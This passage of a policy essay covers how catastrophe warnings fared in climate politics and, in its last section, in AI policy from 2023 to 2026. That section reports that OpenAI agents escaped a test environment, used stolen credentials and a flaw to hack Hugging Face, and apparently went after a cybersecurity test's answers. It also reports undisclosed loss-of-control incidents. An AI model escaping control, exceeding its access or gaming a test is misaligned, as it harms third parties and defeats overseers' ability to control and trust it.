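In a 2012 study, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues found that Americans who knew more science or reasoned better with numbers were slightly less worried about climate change. This is evidence against the common explanation that the public was indifferent because people did not understand the science. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answer basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solve word problems. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers.

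Kahan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, *cultural cognition*, in which people judge evidence of danger partly by what accepting it would imply for their group. They used a questionnaire about values to identify "hierarchical individualists", who respect established authority and dislike interference with business, and "egalitarian communitarians", who distrust industry and want a more equal society. If climate change is dangerous, governments have a reason to restrict industry, which gives the first group a motive to doubt the danger and the second a motive to believe in it. On average, hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4.

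The gap between the two groups was widest among the most knowledgeable participants. Concern rose slightly with test scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap in their ratings of nuclear power was also widest among the top scorers.

Kahan and colleagues tentatively suggested that it is reasonable for each person to adopt their group's view of climate change. One citizen's opinion has practically no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that citizen friends. They imagined an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax, both shunned by their colleagues. People who reason well are also better at finding arguments for their group's view. This behaviour is harmful only when everyone does it, because the public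 then cannot agree about a danger they share.

The gap between the groups is large, about one and a quarter standard deviations. Scientific knowledge accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group. The study is therefore good evidence that scientific knowledge does not close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it. A single survey also can't show that learning science makes anyone more partisan.

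### Do frightening messages backfire?

Feinberg and Willer (2011) made the best-known argument against dire warnings in *Apocalypse Soon?*. They proposed that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warning. In one of their two experiments, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people to unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half got sentences with the opposite message. The people nudged towards believing in a just world were then 29% more sceptical about climate change and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

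Feinberg and Willer also reported that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message reduced scepticism when it ended with solutions and increased it when it didn't. Communicators could easily turn this finding into a rule never to frighten people without telling them what to do.

The experiments were too small to support a rule. With 45 people in two groups, researchers have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, which is very large for a short message. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations as reliably, they would need about 3,100 people. The original researchers came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 participants.

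A much larger test covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, chose 11 messages and exercises suggested by experts and randomly assigned each participant to one of these or to a passage from a literary text. They then measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do a dull task, picking out certain numbers on up to eight web pages, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each page completed.

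| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over the literary text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in place and time | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | "Doom and gloom" text | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

According to the frightening text, quoted on the website Resilience, readers who worried only about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text increased willingness to share even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But it lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief had been low to moderate, and participants who read it planted fewer trees.

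The drop in tree planting may reflect survey fatigue rather than the despair that critics of alarm had predicted. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took longest, and people who have spent more time on a survey may have less patience left for a tedious task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five of the other approaches now increased tree planting. The drop in policy support is harder to explain this way, because answering those questions took little effort.

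The warnings may have affected sharing so strongly because sharing takes little effort. Sharing still helps a campaign that needs attention, and it helps explain why journalists gave the Hothouse Earth paper such alarming headlines. It does not show that attention leads to anything else.

Other research is also mixed. Rode and Ditto (2021) reviewed experiments on emotional appeals and found no consistent answer on whether negative messages motivate people. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) examined two messages in an experiment with 10,527 people. One stated that scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and the other added that they also agree it is a crisis. The first improved people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised their belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and had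 no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no further difference.

These experiments tested fear more than the tail argument. The frightening texts described disasters as possible or on their way, but did not have readers weigh a small chance of ruin against the cost of avoiding it, as Weitzman's comparison with fire insurance does. A similar argument persuaded Taylor, but he was a policy professional.

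### Changing the subject or the solution

If fear did not move people to act, a more attractive reason might. In 2009 the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet argued that presenting climate change in ways that connect with a broader range of Americans could produce the public engagement that policy needed. McCright (2016) quotes him but concludes that, in earlier experiments, such framing had at best a modest influence.

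Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a case for climate policy based on reducing climate risks, creating jobs and new technology, building stronger communities, or improving health. The other three arguments did no better than the one about climate risk, and they did not win over sceptics. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some estimated effects on policy support were negative, though they could easily have arisen by chance.

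Bernauer and McGrath thought people had already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more paragraph could not change their minds. They advised policymakers to keep risk reduction as the main justification, since a new one would take money and attention for an uncertain gain. Each of their groups had a few hundred people at most, so the study could have missed an effect as small as those in the 27-country test. Their result does rule out the large gains that some advocates of reframing had hoped for.

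According to the theory of cultural cognition, hierarchical individualists reject evidence of climate change because they dislike the regulation that usually comes with it. They might accept the same evidence more easily if the proposed remedy celebrated human ingenuity. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. They published the final version in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*.

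Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter emissions limits. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third, for comparison, was about paying for traffic lights. All the participants then read the same alarming article, which the researchers had compiled from real studies. It warned that capping carbon dioxide at 450 to 600 parts per million would not prevent coastal flooding and droughts like the 1930s Dust Bowl.

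Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed less about the article's credibility after the geoengineering story than after the one about emissions limits. Hierarchical individualists rated it 0.17 higher on the researchers' scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. But the groups disagreed just as much after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights, and the gap between their views on how dangerous climate change is did not differ significantly between the stories.

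So the geoengineering story did not reduce the disagreement people already had. It only avoided the extra disagreement that the call for emissions limits produced, mainly in the United States. Kahan and colleagues replied that people in the real world always hear about climate science together with some proposal, so the comparison between proposals is the one that matters. That is fair, but in the news story, scientists presented geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that this does not match mainstream scientific opinion. A communicator who wanted the same effect would have to tell people something that most experts reject.

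### Following the party

Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. People's basic values change too slowly to explain this shift on their own. Conservatives must also have learned that people like them were supposed to doubt the science.

Many political scientists think *elite cues*, statements by party leaders that tell voters where their side stands, drove changes in public opinion on climate change. Guber (2021), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, explains that voters rely on these cues most when the science is far too hard for them to check themselves. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism rose and fell with the cues in the news, especially those from Democrats.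 Republican voters tended to become more doubtful when prominent Democrats spoke up for climate science. According to Big Think, the cues came before the changes in opinion, and those changes did not predict later cues. Merkley and Stecula also showed about 3,000 people a statement of the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported their explanation.

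*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two doubts that many American conservatives share. Conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news makes no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians rarely discuss. Doubt about climate change reaches conservatives largely through politics, while doubt about evolution seems to have other sources.

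A catastrophe warning may be accurate and still lose Republican support because of who repeats it. Some Democrats have considered saying less about climate change. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the party should talk about the cost of living instead, a shift Senator Sheldon Whitehouse opposed. The polling data only weakly support saying less, because they end in 2014 and most Republicans have had time to make up their minds since then.

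Staying silent about climate change could also do harm. People commonly underestimate how many others care about it, and Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, says this can produce a "climate of silence". The study tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, and stressing that climate change matters to others worked best at getting them to share news articles. In a later reply to critics, *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) reported that follow-up studies had replicated some of the effects in representative American samples that included climate change deniers, without a backlash. In the 63-country trial, however, correcting people's misperception of what others think had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing.

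### Which explanation fits best

The evidence gives the least support to the idea that frightening people without offering them a way to act drives them into denial. In the 63-country trial, none of the 11 approaches lowered belief or policy support on average, and the frightening text reduced policy support only among people who were less convinced. In Kahan's geoengineering experiment, the call for stricter limits did not make participants as a whole more dismissive of the alarming article. A weaker version of the idea may still be true. A message that people can achieve things by acting together raised support for climate policy among those who already believed to some degree, but so did several other messages.

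Dislike of the remedy is a plausible explanation, and it fits the interest that Taylor and the Climate Leadership Council took in a market-friendly tax. The experimental evidence for it here is one comparison between two news stories, and there was no gain over the story about traffic lights.

Group identity and elite cues have the most support, and they are partly the same explanation. Leaders tell people which position belongs to their side, and identity gives people a reason to adopt it. The two explanations account differently for Kahan's result about knowledge. He thought that people who reason well use the skill to defend their group. But people who know more science may also follow more political news and so hear more cues from leaders. His survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Identity is not entirely a matter of party, since the average member of each of his groups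 was an independent who only leaned towards one side, and the gap between the groups was larger than their politics would predict.

In the 27-country test, the consensus message worked better on the right, because people on the right had more misperceptions to correct. This is also evidence against a strong version of cultural cognition, in which people reject any fact that threatens their group, since the message should then have worked worst on the right. Rode (2021) had likewise concluded that such messages reliably change what people think scientists believe, with less consistent effects on their other attitudes.

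The best approach in the 63-country trial raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, while the gap between Kahan's two groups, converted to the same scale, was about 42 points. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and only one of the samples was American, but no plausible refinement of a message would close a gap of that size.

### Citizens and officials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary citizens, most of whom answered questions online a few minutes after reading a short text. It is weak evidence about how ministers, civil servants and legislators respond, because they have advisers, read longer documents and hear the same argument many times.

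Kahan's explanation may not apply to politicians in the same way. It assumes that one person's opinion makes no difference to the outcome, but a minister's can. On the other hand, a politician can lose much more than friends by breaking with the group, as Inglis did over a carbon tax. One of the few studies of politicians, *Time to Wake Up* (2021), covers speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and finds that attention to climate change shifted with news stories and outside events. That suggests legislators respond to the news, but it is little evidence of whether the chance of catastrophe affects how they vote.

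Public opinion could still matter indirectly, since elected governments have an incentive to do what most voters want. But in the 63-country trial, whose sample was not fully representative, support for climate policies already averaged 72%, and many of those countries had weak policies. More support of the same mild kind would probably not have changed those policies. Britain's Climate Change Act owed more to an organised minority and competition between parties than to fear among most voters.

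No study described here traced the effect of a frightening message beyond the public to an official text, number or decision, so the experiments do not show where catastrophe warnings belong on the scale of influence.

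## From catastrophe to jobs and industry in climate legislation, 2009 to 2026

Politicians changed how they argued for climate laws before these experiments were done. By 2009, supporters in the United States were talking less about disaster and more about jobs and energy security. After a bill to charge companies for their emissions failed in 2010, they proposed subsidizing clean energy instead. That approach produced the largest climate law in American history in 2022, but Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

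### The bill that failed

The Waxman-Markey bill, named after the Democrats Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, would have set up a *cap-and-trade* system, in which the government issues a limited number of permits to emit greenhouse gases, lets companies trade them, and issues fewer over time. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to Talking Points Memo.

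In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Republicans called the bill a "national energy tax" that would raise bills and drive factories overseas. WBUR's *Senate Democrats Abandon Comprehensive Energy Bill* (2010) reports that the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July 2010 because no Republican would back it.

Many environmentalists blamed the recession or President Obama's lack of leadership. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol doubted both explanations, since the same Congress passed a major health reform during the same recession. In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) put more weight on the Republican Party's move to the right, the Senate's 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats.

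Supporters had not been campaigning mainly on catastrophe. Skocpol describes how they used phrases such as "green jobs" during the fight, and how consultants afterwards urged them to say even less about climate upheaval. The bill's official title was the American Clean Energy and Security Act. The jobs argument had therefore already failed once, when it was paired with a carbon price, so a change of words alone cannot explain why a climate law passed in 2022.

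### Paying instead of charging

The case for abandoning the carbon price starts with the fact that it raises petrol and electricity prices now, while voters can't see its main benefit, which is avoiding a disaster decades later. In response, Skocpol proposed returning part of the permit revenue to households, much like the dividend in the Climate Leadership Council's later plan. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy* (2013) described the appeal as "immediate gratification" in place of an abstract promise of less damage.

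Other advocates preferred subsidies. A subsidy spreads its cost thinly across taxpayers and concentrates its benefit in particular towns, where companies and workers then have a reason to defend it. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*.

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, put $369 billion into energy and climate, mostly through tax credits. The owner of a new wind or solar farm that paid prevailing wages could claim either 30% of the building cost or about 2.75 cents for each kilowatt-hour generated over ten years. Projects in areas that had depended on fossil fuels got a bonus. Buyers of electric cars could claim up to $7,500, and factories earned credits for making solar panels, wind turbine parts and batteries. Other credits supported nuclear power, hydrogen and carbon capture.

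In *Remarks by President Biden on the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* (White House, 2022), Biden began his case for the bill with drug prices and health insurance. He then described the energy money as a way to cut household bills, create manufacturing jobs and address "the climate crisis". He did not describe how that crisis might harm people.

Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, held the deciding Democratic vote in the Senate. His statement in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022) was mostly about inflation and debt. The danger he warned of was dependence on hostile countries for energy, and he praised the bill for supporting all fuels, including fossil fuels.

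Speeches are weak evidence of motive. Many Democrats probably would not have spent $369 billion on clean energy if warming had not worried them, and some may have feared a small chance of catastrophic warming. But that concern did not win over Manchin, who had ruled out a carbon tax in 2021. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of climate policy elites over 12 years, concludes that the two sides remained polarised and that the law passed because it did not penalise fossil fuel interests.

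The voting rule was also different. Democrats passed the law as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority, and won the Senate vote 51 to 50 with no Republican support.

### Which credits survived

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that repealed more than $500 billion of the credits over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's legislative legacy undercut by Trump repeal of IRA climate measures*. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), except for the electric vehicle date, which comes from its *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits*.

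| Credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Buying an electric vehicle | Ended for vehicles acquired after 30 September 2025 |
| New wind and solar farms | Available only if construction began before 5 July 2026 or the farm produces power before 2028 |
| Other new zero-emission power, such as nuclear | Full credit if construction begins before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by roughly 40% for carbon dioxide that companies reuse |
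| Making clean energy parts | Kept in part, at about half the projected cost |

Most of the surviving credits also come with new limits on ties to certain foreign companies. Wind and solar farms that began construction before 2025 keep the older credits.

### Did local benefits protect the law?

Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) calculated in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* that by September 2024 companies had announced about $421 billion of private clean energy investment that could qualify for the credits, $327 billion of it in districts with Republican representatives. Republican districts averaged about $1.5 billion each, and Democratic districts $0.4 billion. They identified 32 Republicans who might resist a full repeal, including 14 who had signed a letter defending the credits. They expected a large-scale repeal to be difficult because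 the party could lose only a few votes and still pass it.

In May 2025 the House passed its version by 215 votes to 214. In the weeks before, 14 Republicans had publicly reaffirmed their support for the credits, and a no vote from any one of them would have defeated the bill. Thirteen voted yes and one missed the vote, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 promised jobs, voted yes.

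The final version passed in July by 218 votes to 214. Thirteen House Republicans had asked the Senate to soften the energy provisions, and pv magazine reports that only one of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted no. Mihan and Fankhauser record no clean energy investment in his district. He had the strongest environmental voting record of any House Republican, but he attributed his vote mainly to the Senate's cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans.

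The size of the investment in a Republican's district made little difference to whether they had signed the 2024 letter. Two (8%) of the 25 whose districts had attracted the most money had signed it, compared with 12 (6%) of the other 195. All of the top 25 voted for the final bill.

Local interests may still have shaped the details. House leaders kept credits for biofuels after members complained, and half of the manufacturing credit survived. Local industry has also swayed votes when less was at stake. When Congress voted in 2023 on whether to allow new tariffs on solar panels, each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of a vote for tariffs, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*. But that was one vote on a narrow issue that divided the solar industry, whereas voting no in 2025 meant blocking the president's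 whole domestic programme.

### What voters noticed

Representatives might have resisted if voters had pressed them to. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 5,026 Americans that measured how far each lived from a new project. Those who lived nearest were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed one than those farthest away in the same state, but no more likely to credit Biden. Overall, 49% of respondents held their governor responsible for such projects and 41% held Biden responsible. Governors commented on the new factories more often than the White House did, and companies spread their thanks widely.

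Interviews around two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, suggest why. *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, found that most local leaders credited the state governments and did not think losing the federal credits would matter. One said that the money was in place and "No taking away incentives is going to change that." In December 2025 Ford announced that it was moving both plants away from electric vehicles and laying off many of the Kentucky workers. Few of the workers who stood to gain were organised locally when the projects began. Residents who disliked the Michigan plant already lived there, and their candidates won seats on the township board.

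The investment had little or no effect on the 2024 election. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment with similar ones that didn't and found no consistent reward or punishment from voters. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found a slight gain for Kamala Harris in counties with federally backed projects.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It compares counties that got the fossil fuel bonus with similar counties that did not. Renewable capacity rose by a third more in the bonus counties, or by about 11% if projects already planned are left out. Support for state renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points, and by 10.5 points among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party. These findings are compatible with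 the survey results, because people can like wind farms more without knowing which politician was responsible for them.

Ted Nordhaus, a nephew of the economist William Nordhaus, called the repeal "the nail in the coffin" for the theory that local benefits protect climate policy in *After the Green Vortex*. He is right about the strong version of the theory, in which money in a district wins its representative's vote within three years. But local benefits may still protect a policy if they have more time to take effect. The 2010 health reform escaped repeal by one Senate vote in 2017, when millions of people knew they could lose their insurance. By contrast, the energy credits went mostly to companies, and many of the factories had not opened by the time of the repeal.

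### Europe and Canada

The European Union changed its arguments but kept more of its policy. The European Commission presented its Green Deal in December 2019, two weeks after the European Parliament declared a climate emergency, and already called it a growth strategy. In February 2025 it added a Clean Industrial Deal, which offered more than €100 billion to help industry cut emissions and stay competitive. On the same day it proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered by its sustainability reporting rules.

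By then Europe had been through an energy price shock, farmers' protests and an election that moved the Parliament to the right. The EU kept its carbon market and its legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. In late 2025 governments and the Parliament agreed on a 90% cut by 2040, but allowed foreign carbon credits to cover up to 5 percentage points of it and delayed a carbon price on heating and road fuels by a year. The new argument came with weaker rules, but opponents of the targets had to amend them in public.

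Canada tested Skocpol's idea of a dividend. Its federal charge on fuels began in 2019 and reached C$80 a tonne in April 2024, and the government returned most of the money to households. At that rate, the charge added about C$8.80 to the price of a 50-litre tank of petrol. A family of four in Ontario received C$280 every three months, and the parliamentary budget office estimated that most households got back more than they paid directly. Drivers saw the charge every time they filled up, but the rebate arrived as a bank deposit. In 2022 Matto Mildenberger and colleagues reported that many Canadians did not know about the rebate or underestimated it, and that telling them the true amount did not persuade them to support the charge.

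The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years to "axe the tax". In March 2025 Mark Carney, the former central banker who had warned of a "tragedy of the horizon", became prime minister, and on his first day he set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. He kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, which voters do not see at the pump. The Liberals had been far behind in the polls but won the April election, though Trump's threats against Canada probably helped them more than ending the consumer charge did.

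### What a jobs argument leaves out

Critics of the shift to jobs and industry object that it gives no reason to act where there is no local gain. Closing a coal plant in a town that is not getting a battery factory, or leaving oil in the ground, makes sense only if the emissions themselves do harm. The jobs argument also does not show how far emissions should fall. Britain's climate advisers could derive an emissions target from a 1% limit on the chance of 4°C of warming, but a jobs target does not imply any limit on warming.

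The American record gives these objections some support. The 2025 law made producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use, eligible for the credit for clean energy parts. That is hard to defend on climate grounds but easy to defend as help for domestic industry. In the tariff vote, Democrats with solar factories in their districts were more likely to back a measure that would have made imported solar panels more expensive, though Biden vetoed it. In the counties Balkir studied, support for renewable energy rose, but support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise comparably, so the subsidies were not building a constituency for stricter policy.

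Neither catastrophe nor jobs had a good record as an argument in Congress, and the choice between them seems to have mattered less than party control and prices. Supporters emphasized jobs in both 2010 and 2022, but won only in 2022, when they faced a lower voting threshold and their policy charged consumers nothing at the pump. The cost of electricity from large new solar plants had also fallen by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, which made subsidies go further. By 2025 the jobs existed, many of them in Republican districts, but Republicans were in power. This fits the earlier experiments, in which arguments based on jobs did no better than one based on climate risk.

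Fear of an unlikely catastrophe reached only the first level of influence in the American laws, through a brief reference to a "climate crisis". The case for jobs and industry reached the third level in 2022 because it helped win the vote that passed the law. It reached the fourth level only for credits that Republicans were willing to keep.

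## Catastrophe arguments in AI policy, 2023 to 2026, and the lessons drawn from climate

While Congress was arguing over clean energy credits, governments were also hearing newer warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The argument has the same structure as Weitzman's. Advanced AI systems might escape human control, or help someone make a weapon that kills millions, and nobody could reverse the result. A modest chance of such a disaster therefore justifies costly precautions, even if the most likely outcome is good.

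A "modest" risk often means about 5%. That was the median answer to one question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which asked for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Weitzman had calculated that removing a one-in-20 chance of humanity's death would be worth ten years of each person's income. That values humanity's survival at 200 years of income per person, so a precaution that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% would be worth one year's income.

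The calculation has all the flaws Weitzman admitted in his own, and its starting number is less well supported. Climate scientists can measure temperature, and they argue about how quickly the probabilities decline above 4.5°C. AI researchers have no such scale, so they have no probability curve whose tail could be fat or thin, and can only guess the probability of an event that has never happened. AI catastrophe is a tail risk, but the mathematics of fat tails has been hard to apply to it.

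Some of the best-known warnings treat catastrophe as the expected outcome, not as a tail risk. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and in 2023 he argued in *Time* that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, grants the article's logic but calls the article "lousy communication". Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain will want a ban, while someone who puts the chance at 5% may settle for modest precautions as insurance.

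### From a one-sentence statement to laws

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That October Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a government institute to test the most capable models, in a speech that described losing control of AI as an unlikely but extreme case. A week later, at a British summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that such models could cause catastrophic harm.

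In his speech, Sunak gave a tail risk as a reason for a decision, which is the third level of influence. The decision also reached the fourth level, because the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute, later renaming it the AI Security Institute. But the institute's work is testing for danger, which, like Britain's research on tipping points, costs far less than prevention.

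The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, opposed by OpenAI, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

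These laws changed what companies have to do, but neither sets a maximum acceptable risk like the 1% chance of 4°C of warming that Britain's climate advisers set. At the federal level the argument lost ground. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on returning to office and did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

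All this happened with little public pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides that families blamed on chatbots. Experts, officials and legislators produced the early AI laws, much as they did the 1992 climate treaty.

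### The autumn of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, in a complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test.

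On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him, and share prices slipped when markets opened the following Monday.

President Trump replied that day in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", ABC News reported, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called the fear "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

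Before the end of the month, Trump nevertheless hosted AI executives at the White House, where he said they signed a voluntary accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also included the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its purpose was to keep America in the lead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have.

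In September President Trump opposed efforts to constrain AI, claiming that they could let China overtake America, according to ABC News. In November he signalled openness to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The warnings had changed his language and produced a task force, but he had not committed to any limit on AI development.

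Other leaders took the warnings more seriously. On 16 September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Five days later leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

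In the Paris Call, governments and companies named "loss of control" as a risk to reduce and promised to share information about serious incidents. The developers also promised to disclose known risks, support outside testing "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. OpenAI was one of these developers, so it had now voluntarily promised something close to what the vetoed Californian bill would have required.

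*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, had counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reported that the text set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Like the 1992 climate treaty, the Paris Call named a danger without setting a numerical limit, but nearly every country joined the climate treaty.

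Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's declaration urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Small states had pressed for a stricter limit on warming at climate summits, but in Barbados they also wanted more of the technology.

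### Arguments or incidents

California's government acted because of the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable". He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI told Boone that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

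Bonta sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so he does not have to prove that AI might end humanity. He needs evidence of what OpenAI did and what it told the public, which an incident can provide but a fat-tail argument cannot.

However, the Bletchley summit, the British institute and the European and Californian laws all came before any incident on this scale. Arguments alone were enough to get governments to test models and require disclosure. The attack led to a lawsuit, a voluntary accord and several declarations within four months, but Congress still appeared deadlocked in September, according to RTL Today.

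A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, predicted something like this. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not produce change proportionate to the problem, and the essay explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, people soon objected that the developers had deliberately switched the guardrails off for a test. The essay expected the news cycle to move on, which was too pessimistic. Amodei revived the story seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and California sued four months after the disclosure. But the pressure came from executives and a state prosecutor, still with no mass movement behind it.

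The two explanations are also hard to separate. Amodei used the attack as an example in an argument about the future. Without years of warnings about loss of control, officials might have treated the attack as an ordinary hack.

### What message tests found

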